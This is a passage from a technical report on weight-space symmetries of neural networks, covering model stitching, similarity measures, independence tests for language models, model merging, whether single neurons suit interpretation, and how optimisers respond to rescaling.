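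The permutations and rescalings therefore account for much of the difference between the networks, but not all of it. They did better than low-rank linear maps, which have more free parameters, so their success isn't due to parameter count. Part of the remaining gap may be there because Godfrey and colleagues missed better permutations. They searched by training a matrix of nonnegative numbers whose rows and columns sum to 1, then rounding it to a permutation.

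The results also depend on the architecture. In a narrow residual network, permuting and rescaling units did better than rank-one maps outside the residual blocks, but worse than every alternative inside them, where the residual connection bypasses the cut. Penalties were generally lower in a wider residual network, except at one layer where accuracy fell to chance. Godfrey and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain this drop.

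#### Comparing activations directly

A second measure, a version of *Procrustes similarity*, needs no trained stitching layer. It scales each unit's activations over the dataset to length 1, finds the best permutation exactly, and measures the remaining distance δ. For n units the score is 1 − δ/(2√n), which equals 1 for a perfect match. The usual version of Procrustes similarity allows any rotation or reflection instead of only permutations.

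| layer | permutation and rescaling | any rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

A score of s in the first column means that the activations of matched units have an average cosine similarity of 1 − 2(1 − s)², which is about 0.71 at layer 3 and 0.38 at layer 10. Even with the best one-to-one pairing, then, matched units in layer 10 are only loosely similar.

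The third measure is a version of *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the two networks' tables of similarities between hidden vectors. Standard linear CKA measures similarity with the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, and doesn't change under rotation. Godfrey and colleagues rescale each unit and use only the largest of these products. Permuting the units leaves the largest product the same, but rotating the hidden vectors generally changes it.

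By this measure, layers at the same depth were the most similar, and later layers were less similar across training runs than early ones. The largest product is not a *positive semi-definite kernel*, meaning a function that behaves like an inner product in some space, which the theory behind CKA requires. Godfrey and colleagues had written that it was, and corrected the claim after Derek Lim sent them a counterexample.

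The largest product of matching coordinates in two vectors doesn't always behave like an inner product. Take x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1) and z = (1, 1). The largest product is 1 for each vector with itself, and also for z with x and z with y. If these numbers were inner products, x, y and z would all be represented by the same vector, so the value for x and y would also be 1, but it is 0. The scores can still be computed, but the theory doesn't support them, and Godfrey and colleagues call the measure "rule-bending". They suggest replacing it with exp(−c|x − y|₁), where |x − y|₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, which has the same symmetries and is positive semi-definite.

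Another problem with plain CKA is that it can be close to 1 for unrelated networks when a layer has many more units than there are test inputs. For example, if two networks have 8,192 units each, with independent random activations, their CKA on 200 inputs is about 8,192/(8,192 + 200), or 0.976. With so many random coordinates, the hidden vectors for different inputs are nearly perpendicular in both networks, so the two tables of similarities between inputs look alike. Godfrey and colleagues used a corrected estimator that avoids this problem.

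### Testing whether one model was derived from another

Independently trained networks match poorly, but a fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's units. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to test whether two models started from independent random weights:

1. Compute the cosine between every row of one model's value projection and every row of the other's, and find the best matching.
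2. Measure how close the matching is to pairing unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, using a rank correlation.
3. Convert the correlation to a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent.

The p-value is valid because neither random initialisation nor a standard optimiser depends on a unit's index. If we shuffled the units of the initial network, training would produce the same final network with its units shuffled in the same way. So if two models are independent, every matching of their units is equally likely. Only one of the two models has to be trained this way, so a developer can test someone else's model without knowing how it was trained. The units of each layer can also be shuffled separately, so the p-values of different layers are independent and can be combined.

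Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. The test detected all 69 related pairs. For several models derived from Llama 2, including one trained on another 750 billion tokens, the p-value was too small for a 64-bit number to represent. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Llama 2-70B. Comparing outputs was less reliable. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but their predictions differed more than those of two independently trained models.

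#### When someone has shuffled the units

Reordering a model's hidden units can hide its origin from this test. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that matches the two models' units once by their gate pre-activations and once by their values, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Reordering moves a unit's gate and value together, so it changes both matchings in the same way and doesn't affect whether they agree.

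Zhu and colleagues conjecture that permuting the gates preserves the function only if the values are permuted in the same way. The identifiability argument for SwiGLU layers confirms this for generic weights.

This test has no exact guarantee, but its scores on the 141 independent pairs spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should. It also gave no false alarm for two OLMo models with the same training data but different initial weights and data order. In the hardest trial, Zhu and colleagues replaced single MLP layers of a Llama 2 descendant with new layers twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The score for the first of these layers was still too small to represent. This fits the result that a SwiGLU layer's function generically determines its units.

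Rescaling the value branch by a positive factor doesn't change the cosine, but negating the branch flips its sign. If a random half of the value vectors are negated, the other half can still reveal the relationship. Negating all of them, along with their down vectors, would probably defeat the test as described, because it would flip the sign of the cosine for every correct pair. Using the absolute value of the cosine should fix this.

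The test also works on parts of models and on models of different sizes. Meta had reported making Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers were kept. In the first MLP, which was cut from 14,336 to 8,192 hidden units, the remaining units came from all parts of the original list. For an ordinary MLP like GPT-2's, Zhu and colleagues first train a gated layer to imitate it. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version then scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while three independent pairs scored between 0.36 and 0.77.

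#### A test that needs no matching

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare a quantity that doesn't depend on the order or scale of the units. For a SwiGLU layer, it is the product

M = W_down W_up = Σ a_i u_iᵀ.

The order of the units doesn't affect the sum, and each a_i u_iᵀ is one of the invariants of a SwiGLU unit. Training pushes M towards a multiple of the identity matrix in all residual networks, related or not, so M can't be compared directly. Thakur and Khoury subtract this multiple of the identity, compute the cosine between the remaining matrices, and average over the layers.

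| model compared with Llama-2-7B | score |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (descendant) | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (descendant) | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama-7B (descendant) | 0.336 |
| seven independent models | at most 0.0004 in size |

Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of instruction-tuned models from four families. This lowered the ordinary cosine similarity between parent and child weights by at least 0.93, but changed their own score by less than 10⁻⁷. On small GPT-2 models, their method took 5 milliseconds per pair, while a version of Git Re-Basin that also handles scale took 388. Models trained from fresh weights to imitate another model's outputs scored about 0.002, so the method detects inherited weights rather than similar behaviour.

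Rotating the residual stream would defeat the test, because it changes M and would destroy the similarity. Thakur and Khoury underestimate this weakness, arguing that the learned gains in RMSNorm rule out such rotations in models like Llama. But Li and Shen show that we can multiply the gains into the next layer's weights and set them to 1, after which any rotation preserves the function. Someone disguising a model could do the same. The second test by Zhu and colleagues would still work, because rotating the stream doesn't change the pre-activations it compares.

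### Merging models after matching

Matching can also help to combine models. Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, used three models descended from Llama-3.1-8B: Llama-3.1-Instruct; Nemotron-Nano, which Nvidia built by adding reasoning skills to Llama-3.1-Instruct; and Tulu3, which the research institute AI2 tuned separately. They subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-Instruct from those of Nemotron-Nano and added the difference to Tulu3, with and without first aligning Tulu3 to Llama-3.1-Instruct.

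| model | average score on six reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Tulu3 | 29.3 |
| Tulu3 plus the difference, no alignment | 63.3 |
| the same, aligned by activations | 63.8 |
| the same, aligned by weights | 64.4 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 69.7 |

Adding the difference raised the average score by 34 points, and alignment added at most 1.1 more. Alignment by weights raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition by 5.3 points but lowered it on OlympiadBench by 1.3.

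Horoi and colleagues permuted the SwiGLU units and also rotated and rescaled parts of attention, but didn't measure the effect of each step separately. The permutation may have changed little, since the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models mostly keep their units in the original order. The weight-matching score added raw inner products for all three matrices, so it didn't account for rescaling of the value branch. This probably matters little for models with a common ancestor, whose scales and signs should still be similar.

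#### Models without a common ancestor

Merging is harder for models that were trained separately. One test is *linear mode connectivity*, which means the loss stays low when the weights of the two models are mixed in any proportion. The *loss barrier* is the highest loss among these mixtures minus the average loss of the two models.

Li and Shen measured barriers for pairs of public checkpoints with the same architecture, including Pythia language models and ViT-Large image classifiers. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. After weight matching, Li and Shen used gradient descent to adjust the continuous symmetries of both models to lower the loss of the mixtures. The table also includes an earlier method, from *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, which adjusts only one model.

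| pair | no matching | weight matching | earlier learned method | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |

For larger models, Li and Shen's method lowered the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B, from 7.50 to 0.55 for a 1.8-billion-parameter pair with the Llama architecture, and from 8.10 to 1.53 for OLMo-7B. The OLMo barrier is still large, since the equal mixture of the models had a perplexity of 51.8, compared with about 11 for the originals.

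Merged models also work less well than low barriers on one text collection suggest. Li and Shen learned the adjustments on WikiText and measured the barriers on held-out text from the same source. A mixture of 10% of one Pythia-6.9B model and 90% of the other had a perplexity of 9.7, below the 13 of either original. The adjustments leave the original models' outputs unchanged but can tune the mixtures to WikiText.

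On other tasks, the merged models performed much worse than the originals. The original Pythia-1B correctly answered 83.9% of the science questions in SciQ and 56.7% of those in ARC-Easy. The merged model scored 64.4% and 37.2%, while mixing without matching gave 35.5% and 29.1%.

These experiments give little evidence of how much the MLP symmetries contribute. Weight matching includes the permutation of hidden units, but by itself it barely lowered the barriers and sometimes raised them. When Li and Shen let the permutations change during learning, none did. The permutations may be a necessary starting point, but no experiment tested this by removing them.

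Most of the improvement came from learning the other symmetries. Without the changes of basis for attention's value and output weights, the barrier for Pythia-160M rose from 0.18 to 0.37. Li and Shen describe rescaling the value branch of gated MLPs, but they don't list it among the transformations their algorithm learns or test its effect. The Pythia models have no value branch, so their results can't show whether this rescaling would help.

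## Do these symmetries make single neurons the right units to interpret?

To interpret a hidden layer, we have to decide whether to examine single neurons or directions that combine several of them. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the intertwiner group could justify the common practice of examining single neurons in ReLU networks. Step by step, the argument is:

1. ReLU's intertwiner group contains exactly the matrices that preserve the neuron axes.
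2. The architecture therefore singles out these axes from all the other directions in the layer.
3. Training tends to place concepts on the axes that the architecture singles out.
4. People who interpret networks should therefore look at single neurons.

Godfrey and colleagues prove the claim about the group. They present the link to interpretability as speculation and test it with experiments.

### Which axes the nonlinearity singles out

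Neuron i's axis is the ray from the origin through e_i, the activation vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The theorem makes two statements:

- An invertible matrix belongs to the ReLU group if and only if it maps the set of neuron axes to itself.
- If every member of the group maps some finite set of rays to itself, each ray in the set is a neuron axis or its opposite.

For the first statement, a matrix that permutes the axes must send each e_j to a positive multiple of some e_i, so it is a permutation matrix times a positive diagonal matrix. For the second, stretching the first coordinate of (1, 1) by 2, 3, 4 and so on gives (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1) and so on, which all point in different directions. Any set that contains the ray through (1, 1) and stays the same under the whole group must therefore be infinite.

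GELU's permutations also preserve the neuron axes, but they preserve other finite sets of rays as well. For example, in a layer with two GELU neurons, swapping the neurons leaves the ray through (1, 1) in place. The symmetry group alone therefore doesn't distinguish a GELU layer's axes from these other sets.

A short argument that doesn't use rescaling covers both activations. Suppose we describe the layer in new coordinates y = Cx, with C invertible, and require the nonlinearity to act on each new coordinate separately. For each row i there must then be a function τ_i with

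Σ_j c_ij σ(x_j) = τ_i(Σ_j c_ij x_j).

If c_ij and c_ik are both nonzero, differentiating with respect to x_j and x_k shows that σ′(x_j) and σ′(x_k) both equal the derivative of τ_i. Since this holds for all x_j and x_k, σ′ is constant and σ is affine. For any non-affine activation, each row of C therefore has only one nonzero entry, and the new axes are the neuron axes up to order, scale and sign.

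In a SwiGLU layer, multiplying a neuron's value weights by a negative number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so the function determines a line for each neuron but not which direction along it is positive.

The argument fails where no nonlinearity follows. An MLP's output, including a bilinear layer's, goes straight into the residual stream, whose coordinates we can rotate if we adjust the other weights to match. Pearce and colleagues therefore choose output directions by means other than picking single coordinates, and study the eigenvectors for each direction. Godfrey and colleagues joined separately trained small vision transformers between blocks, where no activation function acts. As they expected, accuracy fell sharply when the joining layer could only permute and positively rescale coordinates.

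### Why special axes need not carry concepts

A layer can have special axes without having any concept on them. Suppose four ReLU neurons represent six features, and each feature sets a different pair of neurons to 1 and leaves the others at 0. A neuron in the next layer can detect the feature for neurons 1 and 2 by computing max(0, h_1 + h_2 − 1):

| active pair | activations | detector for neurons 1 and 2 |
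|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |

Six such detectors can identify all six features if only one is present at a time. Each of the four neurons responds to three features, so no single neuron identifies any of them. Yet this layer has the same intertwiner group as any other ReLU layer with four neurons.

Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts *polysemantic*, and call storing more features than there are neurons *superposition*. With 3,072 neurons, pairs alone could represent about 4.7 million features, but features that occur together interfere. If the features for neurons 1 and 2 and for neurons 3 and 4 occur together, all four neurons are active, and the detectors for all six pairs of them respond even though only two of the features are present. The scheme therefore suits features that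 rarely occur together.

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that superposition may help explain why separately trained networks match less well in deeper layers. If each training run assigns features to different combinations of neurons, no permutation can match the neurons of one network to those of another. The match also worsened with depth in networks with the same number of channels in every layer, so increasing width doesn't seem to be the cause.

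### Rotating the axes

In the retraining experiment by Godfrey and colleagues described earlier, a ReLU network recovered better after a random transformation from the group than after a random rotation. This supports the claim that the neuron axes matter to the computation, but we can't tell from accuracy whether neurons correspond to concepts.

The other experiment measured interpretability directly, using *network dissection*, a 2017 method by Bau and colleagues. It uses images in which people have labelled the pixels that show particular colours, textures, objects or scenes. For each channel of an image network, the method marks the places where the activation is in its top 0.5%. The channel counts as interpretable if the overlap between these places and the labelled regions for some concept exceeds 4% of the total area that the two cover.

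Bau and colleagues found that randomly rotating the activations in one layer of an image network reduced the number of interpretable directions. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on three networks trained on ImageNet. They rotated the activations gradually, from the original axes to random ones, and counted interpretable directions along the way.

| network | activation function on the output examined | interpretable directions under rotation |
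|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | fewer |
| ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU | none | about the same |
| ConvNeXt | none | more |

The contrast between the two versions of ResNet-50 is good evidence that the activation function helps align concepts with neurons. The modified version was still a working classifier, with 76.1% accuracy. Both networks without the final activation also had far fewer interpretable directions on any given set of axes.

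The increase in ConvNeXt is harder to explain, because without an activation function the argument gives no reason for the neuron axes to be more or less interpretable than random directions. Inside the residual blocks of both versions of ResNet-50, the share of interpretable directions also tended to rise with rotation, which Godfrey and colleagues call surprising. ReLU acts inside those blocks, so this result counts against the general claim that ReLU makes neurons more interpretable than other directions.

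### Comparing whole layers

We can avoid choosing axes by comparing the tables of inner products between activation vectors described earlier, because rotating the activations leaves these tables unchanged. Neuroscientists use such tables, called *representational similarity matrices*, to compare networks with brains.

But Theiss and colleagues show that the table can change greatly while the function stays the same. Take a ReLU layer that computes max(0, x_1) with one neuron. Add a neuron that computes max(0, 3x_2) and has outgoing weight zero, and compare the inputs P = (1, 0), Q = (1, 1) and R = (0, 1):

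| pair of inputs | similarity before | similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 1 |
| P and R | 0 | 0 |
| Q and R | 0 | 9 |

The output is still 1 for P and Q and 0 for R. But Q now looks much more similar to R than to P, and the correlation between the two columns is −0.41.

Theiss and colleagues constructed stronger examples from networks trained on exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Some networks that computed the same function had nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices, and some that computed different functions had highly correlated ones.

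For ReLU, the range of possible correlations with a fixed reference matrix grows with width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. With P generic test inputs, where P is at most one more than the input dimension, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the function's minimum are enough to bring the correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 images, that is 4,949 extra neurons. Rescaling neurons in a GELU layer would change the function, but adding spare neurons and duplicating them can still change the layer's matrix.

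The ambiguity can disappear if we choose among the equivalent weights by a further rule. Theiss and colleagues study the weights with the smallest sum of squares, counting biases. In the example, this rule sets the spare neuron's incoming weights to zero, which restores the original similarities. For ReLU layers, they prove that the rule gives a unique similarity matrix under two conditions:

- **The folds are enough.** At each fold, we can divide the total outgoing weight between neurons that face opposite ways, without negative shares, and reproduce the whole function within the given width.
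- **The division is unique.** It is enough that the matrices of products of outgoing and incoming weights for different folds, counting biases, are linearly independent.

How much each fold counts in the similarity matrix then depends on how much it contributes to the function, and spare neurons contribute nothing. The theorem doesn't prove that training finds these weights. Without evidence about which of the equivalent sets of weights a network has, a similarity matrix is weak evidence about what the network computes.

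### Evidence from language models

Language models offer a more direct test, because researchers often replace their neurons with learned features. A *transcoder* is a wide network trained to imitate an MLP while using only a few of its own hidden units, called features, at a time. If neurons were poor units to interpret, we might expect most of these features to point in directions other than those of single neurons.

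In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for gated models. Many features closely matched a single neuron in both their incoming and outgoing weights. In the late layers of Gemma models, these features accounted for 57.9% of feature activations at 1 billion parameters and 82.8% at 27 billion.

The features that matched neurons were also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared two transcoders trained from different random seeds, each with about 32,000 features. About 7,600 of the 8,100 features that matched neurons had a close counterpart in the other transcoder, compared with only about 2,200 of the other 24,000. This suggests that many of the remaining directions depend on the transcoder's training run and are not fixed by the MLP.

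The evidence for neurons is much weaker in early layers, where such features were rare. Neurons also failed to isolate narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but the neuron's weaker activations mixed more topics.

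*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits neurons into smaller parts without running any text through the model. The method multiplies a weight vector by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a neuron promotes one clear concept, a few tokens should have extreme scores, a pattern detected by *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron from a known set of single-concept neurons had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in the same layers.

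For neurons that mix concepts, the method searches for nearby directions with higher kurtosis. It hides the main tokens of each direction it finds, then searches again. To test these directions, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write texts that did or didn't fit the description. A direction passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron more strongly than the others. Depending on the model and layer, 46–71% passed, compared with 33–49% for directions from sparse autoencoders and 17–25% for a random baseline. A neuron can therefore be a useful starting point even when it isn't the smallest meaningful unit.

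*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* provides another kind of evidence by comparing the directions of each neuron's input weights (the gate and value vectors) and output weights (the down vector) in 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write to a direction similar to one they read, rising to 50% in some early-middle layers. Most of these neurons strengthen the direction that their value vector reads, while the gate responds to a roughly perpendicular direction. In the last layers of all 12 models, the median cosine between the value and down vectors is negative, so neurons there tend to weaken the direction they read.

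Cosines between weight vectors don't always reflect similarity of meaning. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron's gate and value vectors can therefore be perpendicular and still both respond to the same concept. The paper's case studies suggest that this happens in many neurons, though the neurons studied were chosen because they looked interpretable.

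### Are the measurements invariant?

In a SwiGLU or GEGLU layer, we can rescale or negate a neuron's value vector and compensate in its down vector. If this change alters a measurement, the measurement partly reflects an arbitrary choice of weights.

| measurement | effect of the change | invariant alternative |
|---|---|---|
| cosine between value and down vectors | none | not needed |
| cosine between gate and down vectors | sign can flip | absolute value |
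| kurtosis of the down vector's token scores | none | not needed |
| tokens that the down vector promotes | can swap with those it suppresses | give the sign of the activation too |
| sum or difference of value and gate vectors | direction can change | scale both vectors to length 1 first |
| neurons with the largest activations in a layer | the list can change | multiply each activation by the length of the down vector |

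*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* handles signs correctly by keeping the sign of the cosine between the value and down vectors and using absolute values for cosines that involve the gate. One of its example neurons promotes the word "when" if its activation is negative, but would do so for a positive activation in an equivalent network with the signs of its value and down vectors flipped. The cosines also require the convention for normalisation gains described earlier.

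Avrahamy and colleagues use a signal based on kurtosis, which doesn't depend on a vector's length or sign, so the symmetries leave it unchanged. On the input side, they analyse the gate vector, whose length and sign the symmetries can't change.

Shabalin and Piotrowski match neurons with transcoder features by adding or subtracting the raw gate and value vectors, and the directions of both results depend on the vectors' relative scale. If the gate is (1, 0) and the value is (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1). Multiplying the value by 10 changes the sum to (1, 10), whose cosine with (1, 1) is only 0.77. Scaling both vectors to length 1 first removes this dependence. The sum and difference are then also eigenvectors of the neuron's bilinear approximation, which is accurate when the gate is strongly positive. If trained gate and value vectors already have similar lengths, this scaling will make little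 difference.

They also keep only the neurons with the largest activations in a layer, typically about 50. After they trained a linear map to correct the output, this reduced MLP preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. But multiplying a neuron's value vector by 10 and dividing its down vector by 10 makes its activations 10 times as large without changing its contribution to the full MLP, so the neuron may displace another from the list. Ranking neurons by the size of their contribution, the activation times the length of the down vector, would give the same selection for every rescaled version of the model.

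## Does training treat equivalent weights alike?

Two ReLU or SwiGLU networks can compute the same function with differently scaled weights. They then have equal losses on any data but different gradients, so they generally stop being equivalent after one training step.

### Gradients under rescaling

Let L be the loss as a function of one ReLU unit's weights, with all the other weights fixed. Since rescaling preserves the function,

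L(cw, cb, a/c) = L(w, b, a) for every c > 0.

When we differentiate both sides with respect to w, the chain rule puts a factor of c on the left, so the gradient at the rescaled incoming weights is the original gradient divided by c. The same holds for the bias. For the outgoing weights the factor is 1/c, so their gradient is multiplied by c.

The two-unit ReLU network from the start of the report outputs 7 at x = (2, 1). Suppose the target is 6 and the loss is half the squared error. The second column shows the same network after multiplying unit 1's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weight by 3.

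| | original | rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| unit 1's w, b and a | (1, 1), −2 and 3 | (3, 3), −6 and 1 |
| gradient for w | (6, 3) | (2, 1) |
| gradient for b | 3 | 1 |
| gradient for a | 1 | 3 |
| output before the step | 7 | 7 |
| output after a step with learning rate 0.01 | 6.17 | 6.57 |

Relative to their own size, the enlarged incoming weights move one-ninth as far as before, and the shrunken outgoing weight moves 9 times as far. For a general factor c, these ratios are 1/c² and c².

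In a SwiGLU layer, multiplying the value vector u by κ and dividing the down vector a by κ divides u's gradient by κ and multiplies a's gradient by κ, while the gate's gradient doesn't change. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim checked the predicted gradient sizes in transformers. The relative error was at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for SwiGLU layers but reached 20% for GELU layers, where rescaling isn't a symmetry.

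### What gradient flow conserves

*Gradient flow* is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each weight then changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*, prove that the gradient is perpendicular to every direction in which a continuous symmetry moves the weights. For ReLU rescaling, we can see this by differentiating L(cw, cb, a/c) with respect to c at c = 1. The loss doesn't depend on c, so

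w·∇_w L + b·∇_b L − a·∇_a L = 0.

In the example, the first two terms give 9 − 6 = 3 and the last gives 3 × 1 = 3. Let D = |w|² + b² − |a|². Under gradient flow, D changes at −2 times the left side of this equation, which is zero, so D keeps its initial value throughout training. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024) give this derivation for each hidden unit without biases in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*.

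The same calculation works for every layer that allows rescaling:

| layer | conserved for each unit |
|---|---|
| ReLU | squared length of (w, b) minus squared length of a |
| squared ReLU | squared length of (w, b) minus twice the squared length of a |
| SwiGLU, GEGLU | squared length of u minus squared length of a |
| ReGLU, bilinear | the SwiGLU quantity, and the same with g in place of u |

(The gated rows assume no biases.) GELU and SiLU layers have no such quantity, because permutations are not continuous.

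In the example, D is −3 for the original unit 1 and 53 for the rescaled one. Gradient flow therefore can't turn one version into the other, and it may not be able to reach the same functions from both. In the original version, a² = |w|² + b² + 3, so the outgoing weight can't fall below 1.73 and therefore can't change sign. In the rescaled version, it can pass through zero. Nurisso and colleagues show that when a network has one output, units whose outgoing weight can't change sign can keep gradient flow from reaching the best solution. This problem disappears with two or more inputs and outputs, because an outgoing vector can rotate to the opposite direction without shrinking to zero. It therefore doesn't affect a transformer's MLP, which has hundreds of outputs.

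Real training takes finite steps, which change D slightly. The step in the example moves it from −3 to −2.9947.

### Weight decay and balanced lengths

Weight decay adds a pull towards zero, so that each weight θ changes at the rate −∇_θ L − λθ. The gradient terms in D cancel as before, which leaves

dD/dt = −2λD.

D therefore shrinks exponentially towards zero, whatever the data. This alone doesn't make the two lengths equal, because without a loss gradient, decay would multiply all the weights by the same factor and leave the ratio of the lengths unchanged, as Kim points out. But the loss usually keeps a useful unit from vanishing. If the product of its two lengths settles at a nonzero value while the difference between their squares goes to zero, the lengths must become equal. In both versions of unit 1, both lengths would become 2.71, counting the bias, if the unit's contribution to the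 function stayed the same. In a SwiGLU unit, the value and down vectors would end up with equal lengths.

Training can fix these lengths even though the function doesn't. If a trained unit has very unequal lengths, the cause is its initialisation, the optimiser, incomplete training or a later edit to the weights.

The pull can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, decay alone takes about 11,600 steps to halve D. The argument also assumes that updates follow the gradient, but the updates of AdamW, a common optimiser for transformers, don't. Kim trained ReLU transformers with AdamW for 30,000 steps and compared the norms of the two matrices in each MLP. The largest ratio between the two norms grew by about 4% in one model and 10% in another.

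### What standard optimisers do

An optimiser is *equivariant* under a symmetry if two networks related by that symmetry stay related by it when they train on the same data. All the common optimisers are equivariant under permutations of hidden units, which the test for independently trained models relied on. Adam is also equivariant under the sign flips of SwiGLU's value branch, because flipping the sign of a gradient flips the sign of Adam's update, although Shirodkar writes that Adam is equivariant only under permutations.

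Rescaling is different because weights that are c times larger need updates c times larger to keep the two networks equivalent, but their gradients are c times smaller.

| | update of the enlarged weights | update of the shrunken weights |
|---|---|---|
| needed for equivalence | c times larger | c times smaller |
| gradient descent, with or without momentum | c times smaller | c times larger |
| Adam without its stabilising constant, Lion | unchanged | unchanged |

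Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so the scale of the gradient cancels. Lion uses only the sign of a similar average. Both reduce the mismatch from c² to c but don't remove it. Suppose a model computes the product ab with loss (ab)²/2, and Adam's first step changes each weight by 0.01. Starting from (1, 1), the product becomes 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980. Starting from (10, 0.1), it becomes 9.99 × 0.09 = 0.899.

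Kim proves that no standard optimiser is equivariant under rescaling if the original and rescaled networks use the same learning rate. The proof covers any optimiser whose update to each matrix depends only on that matrix's gradients, apart from weight decay, and whose updates stay bounded as the gradients shrink towards zero. AdamW would be equivariant only if we multiplied each weight's learning rate by that weight's scale factor and divided its weight decay and stabilising constant by the same factor. Some unusual rules are equivariant, including one that multiplies each matrix's gradient by the squared norm of its partner's gradient.

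*Muon*, a newer optimiser, sets all the singular values of each update matrix to 1. Rescaling a whole matrix therefore leaves its update unchanged, as with Adam. Rescaling only some of the hidden units can also change the updates of the others, because Muon processes the matrix as a whole.

### How much the scale affects training

Kim measured the effect by rescaling transformers before training. In the SwiGLU runs, Kim multiplied each layer's value matrix by a factor that grew exponentially with depth and divided the down matrix by the same factor. In some runs, Kim also periodically rebalanced the two matrices' norms and penalized any imbalance. The table gives the best validation perplexity over 30,000 training steps on WikiText-103 (lower is better).

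| layers | largest factor | no rebalancing | rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 31.79 | 31.88 |
| 12 | 3 | 31.98 | 31.80 |
| 12 | 9 | 32.48 | 31.77 |
| 12 | 27 | 33.37 | 31.85 |
| 48 | 1 | 28.48 | 28.42 |
| 48 | 12,000 | 63.24 | 28.46 |

Each entry comes from a single random seed, so differences of around 0.1 mean little. The jump from 28 to 63 is far too large to come from the choice of seed, but it occurs at a factor of 12,000, which nobody would use to start training.

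Training undid part of the imbalance. In the 12-layer model, rescaling by a factor of 9 should make one matrix's norm about 81 times the other's at the start. By the end, the ratio was about 2. These runs don't show how much of this was due to weight decay and how much to Adam, which makes equally large updates to both matrices and so changes the smaller one proportionally more.

In the experiments with seven seeds, rebalancing made no useful difference to a ReLU model with 101 million parameters when no rescaling was imposed. Perplexity was 22.88 without rebalancing and 22.91 with it. For a SwiGLU model with 31 million parameters, the difference was 0.02.

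Rebalancing helped when Kim rescaled the attention and SwiGLU layers of a partly trained 124-million-parameter model and then resumed training with a fresh optimiser. The rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001 at the restart but raised final perplexity from 20.84 to 24.62. With rebalancing, final perplexity was 20.85. In a separate test on the 31-million-parameter model, Kim kept the optimiser's running averages and converted them to the new scale, and the penalty was only about 0.06.

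Rebalancing can also make equivalent checkpoints train identically. If we bring both to equal norms, convert their running averages to match, and use the same data and settings, the two runs start from the same numbers and remain identical.

### Measurements based on gradients

As the pruning example early in the report showed, the scale of the weights also affects methods that use gradients to measure importance. For a SwiGLU unit, multiplying u by c and dividing a by c changes the combined squared gradient to

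|∇_u L|²/c² + c²|∇_a L|².

If both gradients are nonzero, a large enough c makes this score as high as we like.

In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim also tested SwiGLU units in TinyLlama. The lists of units with the largest gradients before and after a function-preserving rescaling had a median overlap of only 0.352. Most of the other tests were on attention. Across 66 of them, the three heads with the largest gradients before rescaling and the three with the largest after it had a median of one head in common.

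Private training methods limit each example's influence on the model by shrinking, or *clipping*, its gradient if the gradient exceeds a threshold. In the median test, rescaling moved the gradients of 20.8% of the examples across the threshold.

A simple correction is to multiply the norm of each block of weights by the norm of its gradient. Rescaling multiplies one norm by c and divides the other by c, so their product stays the same. In all 66 tests, this score picked the same top three heads before and after rescaling. An invariant score can still be a poor guide to importance. Kim notes that pruning can harm accuracy even after balancing the weights.

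### Optimisers that respect rescaling

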